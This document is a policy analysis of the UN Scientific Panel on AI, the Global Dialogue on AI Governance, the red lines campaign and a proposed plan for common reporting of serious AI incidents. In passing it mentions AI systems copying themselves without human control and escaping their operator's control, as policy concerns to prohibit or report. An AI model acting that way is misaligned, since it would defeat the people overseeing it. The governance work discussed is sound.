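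Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The statement does not estimate how likely such harm is, so quoting it as a UN forecast would misrepresent it.

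The Panel has to write its own working methods, and outsiders' ways of influencing its next report depend on them. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the task to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

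The AI Panel is more independent of governments than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summary line by line, which makes the summary hard for them to disown, but each assessment takes six or seven years. The AI Panel can report every year without UN review or approval of its findings, but governments can more easily ignore findings they had no part in. The United States objected to the AI Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

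The Panel's independence from other interests is also in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and that it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Tucker and colleagues also object that the emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some prominent members.

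That last criticism seems overstated. Of the eight main findings in the preliminary report, only two deal mostly with testing and controlling advanced systems. Four concern the concentration of AI, unequal access and the conditions that make AI useful, and the other two cover disinformation and human rights. But the critics are right that readers cannot check how the Panel chose or ranked its topics, because the Panel has not explained it.

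This matters for safety organisations because one co-chair, Bengio, is unusually sympathetic to them. He also helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. If safety groups relied on private contact with him, they would confirm the critics' suspicions and make the findings easier to dismiss. They would do better to publish their evidence, send it to the whole Panel, and support the proposal by Tucker and colleagues that the Panel publish what it receives and how it responds.

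The Panel says it does not know how much AI increases the danger that non-state groups could cause a pandemic, so careful experiments on that question would be especially useful. It also plans a brief on how well different ways of governing AI work. Research on whether incident reporting has made aviation or medicine safer would be relevant to it.

Organisations can also reach the Panel through governments. The Panel's co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and a late draft of Resolution 79/325 (United Nations, 2025) describes these sessions as a chance to hear views. A friendly delegation could use a session to ask why the Panel has not studied a particular risk.

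### The agenda of the second Dialogue

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the new co-chairs were still working out their roadmap in mid-November 2026, so the choice of themes was open. The first co-chairs had written that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors have to find subjects on which governments can still agree.

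The Center on International Cooperation suggests using the Panel's findings to guide the consultations. Its January 2026 paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had gone further by proposing that the Panel help develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. None of the four areas of convergence includes such a framework. The proposal also fits poorly with the Panel's mandate, because deciding what companies must disclose is a policy choice. The Panel could more safely report which tests work and leave the thresholds to governments.

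Timing is a simpler problem that safety organisations could help to fix. The Panel released its 2026 findings five days before the Dialogue, which left ministries almost no time to study them and instruct their delegates. Organisations could ask for the next report to be released by the end of March 2027. They would not need to agree on any risk to make this request, and groups that care about jobs or children's rights would have the same reason to support it.

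The second Dialogue may be the last, because the current mandate covers only one more meeting, whereas the Panel has a three-year remit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). António Guterres, who proposed several AI initiatives in Geneva, leaves office as Secretary-General at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing that work as a key task for his successor, who will also recommend candidates for the next Panel if governments keep the present rules.

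### The red lines deadline

The most ambitious recent campaign on AI safety, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people supported it at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some AI company staff.

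The call let governments decide which limits to set on AI and gave only examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and preventing systems from copying themselves without human control. This helped people with different concerns sign the same text, but it also meant governments had no draft to accept or reject.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The co-chairs' areas of convergence include no red lines, although civil society coalitions had drawn up their own list of prohibitions. The work on autonomous weapons is the closest thing to a negotiation, but it may not produce binding rules.

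The red lines call gave governments an ambitious deadline of about 15 months, but Canada had given them only 14 to agree on a landmine treaty. The landmine campaign, however, had a government to host the signing, a draft treaty and a new forum for negotiations, none of which the red lines call had.

The call for red lines may still have influenced the agenda, since several organisations asked for red lines in their submissions to the Dialogue. But the UN human rights office had already recommended bans and moratoria on some AI systems in 2021, and campaigners were using its report before the call existed. The call's one lasting advantage is that two of its supporters, Ressa and Bengio, now co-chair the Panel. They cannot recommend red lines in that role, though, and their earlier support gives sceptical governments a reason to question the Panel's neutrality.

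### From Bletchley to New Delhi

AI summits began with safety as their main subject and moved away from it as they grew.

| Summit | Access for civil society | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A few dozen research institutes and campaign groups among about 150 invited participants | Declaration recognising a potential for "catastrophic" harm; a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Limited, at a smaller and partly online meeting | Safety promises from 16 companies; 27 countries and the EU agree to work on thresholds for severe risks |
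| Paris, February 2025 | Much wider, with a public consultation beforehand | No agreed thresholds; the United States and the United Kingdom refuse to sign the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wide, with many sessions run by outside groups | Proposals on incidents, but no binding commitment |

Safety organisations had their best results at the British summit, which had the narrowest access, but the narrow access was probably not the cause. The British government already wanted a summit on extreme risks and invited institutes that worked on them, while more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, protested that the summit had marginalised the people AI was already affecting. As hosts, France and India cared more about investment and development. The host's priorities therefore seem to matter more to safety groups than how many of them get in.

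The most durable result is the series of scientific assessments that governments at Bletchley commissioned under Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. The UN Panel cites it for some of its main points, including how much the public depends on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe. Evidence from a small summit has thus reached a body that reports to 193 governments. However, Bengio led both efforts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

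Safety groups used the New Delhi summit to meet officials. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety, held a session with leaders from Singapore, Malaysia, the OECD and the World Bank, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Digital Watch says the proposals included transparent incident reporting and an international centre for responding to incidents. MAP-AI also began work at the summit on its submissions to the UN Dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Meetings and preparation of this kind may be the best use of a summit for organisations not invited to the main event.

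### Possible allies and obstacles

The most promising allies are middle powers, meaning countries with skilled diplomats and some technical expertise but few or none of the leading AI companies. They cannot control the most advanced models, so they have good reason to want rules that bind the countries that can. Singapore is a plausible partner, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. The Republic of Korea hosted the 2024 summit, but its ambassador must act impartially as co-chair of the Dialogue, so other governments would be better placed to propose wording.

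The United States is the largest obstacle, although its absence from the UN talks is often exaggerated. It missed the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did take part in Geneva in July 2026, at a low level. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, gave a speech there about adoption and economic growth. But *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国* (留白, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Christian Science Monitor* article, names only a Commerce Department official and places the White House speech at another meeting the next day.

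Either way, no senior American took part, and others have begun to adjust. Linda Bonyo, founder of a Kenyan legal organisation, told the *Monitor* that online meetings used to take place in the East African afternoon so that Americans could join, but now take place in the morning, which suits China. Even a low-level delegation can still object to a text, so the United States could block common understandings that depend on consensus while doing little to shape them.

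China supports a UN role but is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in July 2026. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously yet, but thought the UN would achieve little unless China and the United States cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

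The heads of AI companies became unexpected allies in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving governments the power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

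These statements make it harder for governments to dismiss safety concerns as the fears of outsiders who do not understand the technology. But the executives also have commercial interests, since rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect their companies from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The executives' proposals are also aimed mainly at American lawmakers and at one another, so they may have little effect on a UN text. A safety organisation can test a company's support by asking it to back a specific duty that would burden it, such as reporting its own failures to an outside body.

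### Capitals or the UN?

Critics of UN lobbying argue that organisations can achieve more by lobbying national governments. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. National governments can also act quickly and in ways that no UN body can. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. On this view, a small institute should spend its money in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and perhaps in Sacramento, since California already has its own law on advanced AI.

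The UN can establish shared facts and expectations. The Panel's co-chairs described their findings as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. A common baseline matters most for countries that cannot produce their own assessment. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Officials in those countries still decide which systems their hospitals and ministries buy, and a shared definition of an unacceptable failure would help them ask suppliers the same questions.

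The case for lobbying national governments rather than the UN is stronger when the aim is to restrain a particular developer, because only a few governments can do that. There is also little evidence yet that a UN finding has changed US policy. But the two kinds of work overlap, because an institute that persuades its own ministry can influence both national law and a UN text with the same briefing. Most safety organisations should therefore put most of their effort into lobbying national governments, and choose one or two requests that their governments could put forward at the UN.

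### One request: common reporting of serious incidents

The following plan is the author's own analysis. Organisations concerned with AI safety would ask for one sentence in the common understandings: governments will work towards common reporting of serious AI incidents, with a shared definition and support for countries that need it.

A serious incident would be an event in which a civilian AI system escapes its operator's control or causes a death, a grave injury, major disruption to an essential service or a serious violation of human rights. Including human rights would give rights groups a reason to back the definition, and the offer of support would give developing countries one too. Limiting the definition to civilian systems keeps the request within the Dialogue's mandate.

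Governments could build on existing work on incident reporting. The OECD has an incident database and a set of categories, and the G7 discussed sharing incidents in June 2026. EU law will require reports on high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed its rules for these systems by 16 months. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York's limit is 72 hours. A speaker in a United Nations transcript called for "minimum practical compatibility" in incident reporting and other areas, with each country phasing it in according to its capacity.

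The dates before May and between May and September are suggestions, because the consultations had no published timetable in mid-November.

| Date | Step | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2027 | Safety and rights groups agree on the sentence | Groups from several regions sign one text | Each group adds its own demands |
| End of February | Organisations brief their ministries | A government agrees to propose the sentence | Officials offer only sympathy |
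| End of March | The Panel considers evidence on reporting | It assesses which reporting systems work | It mentions incidents only in passing |
| 3–4 May | The Dialogue meets in New York | Governments from several regions support the idea | Only outside organisations raise it |
| June–August | Governments negotiate the common understandings | The shared definition survives | The text only encourages "sharing experience" |
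| September | Governments review the Global Digital Compact | They name a body to draft the form and set a deadline | They welcome the idea and assign it to nobody |
| September 2028 | Countries start exchanging reports | Authorities use them to warn one another | Few reports arrive |

The request would most likely fail either at the end of February, if no government agreed to propose it, or during the summer, when the United States might object to a UN reporting system and other governments might fear exposing weaknesses in their networks. Supporters could answer that countries would report voluntarily, that sensitive details would go only to national authorities, and that the OECD could maintain the form. If one government still refused, the others could adopt the form among themselves.

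The plan has seven steps, which is a reason for caution. If each had an 80% chance of success and all were needed, the plan would succeed about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). But the plan could work without the Panel's help, and a country could put the definition into its own law even if the UN text failed. Even if the plan succeeded, voluntary reporting would miss incidents that companies prefer to hide, so organisations would still need to press for national laws that require reporting.

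If the sentence appeared in the final text, the campaign could not automatically claim credit, because others had asked for incident reporting first. A better sign of its influence would be a government proposal that copied an unusual detail from its paper, such as including systems that escape their operator's control.
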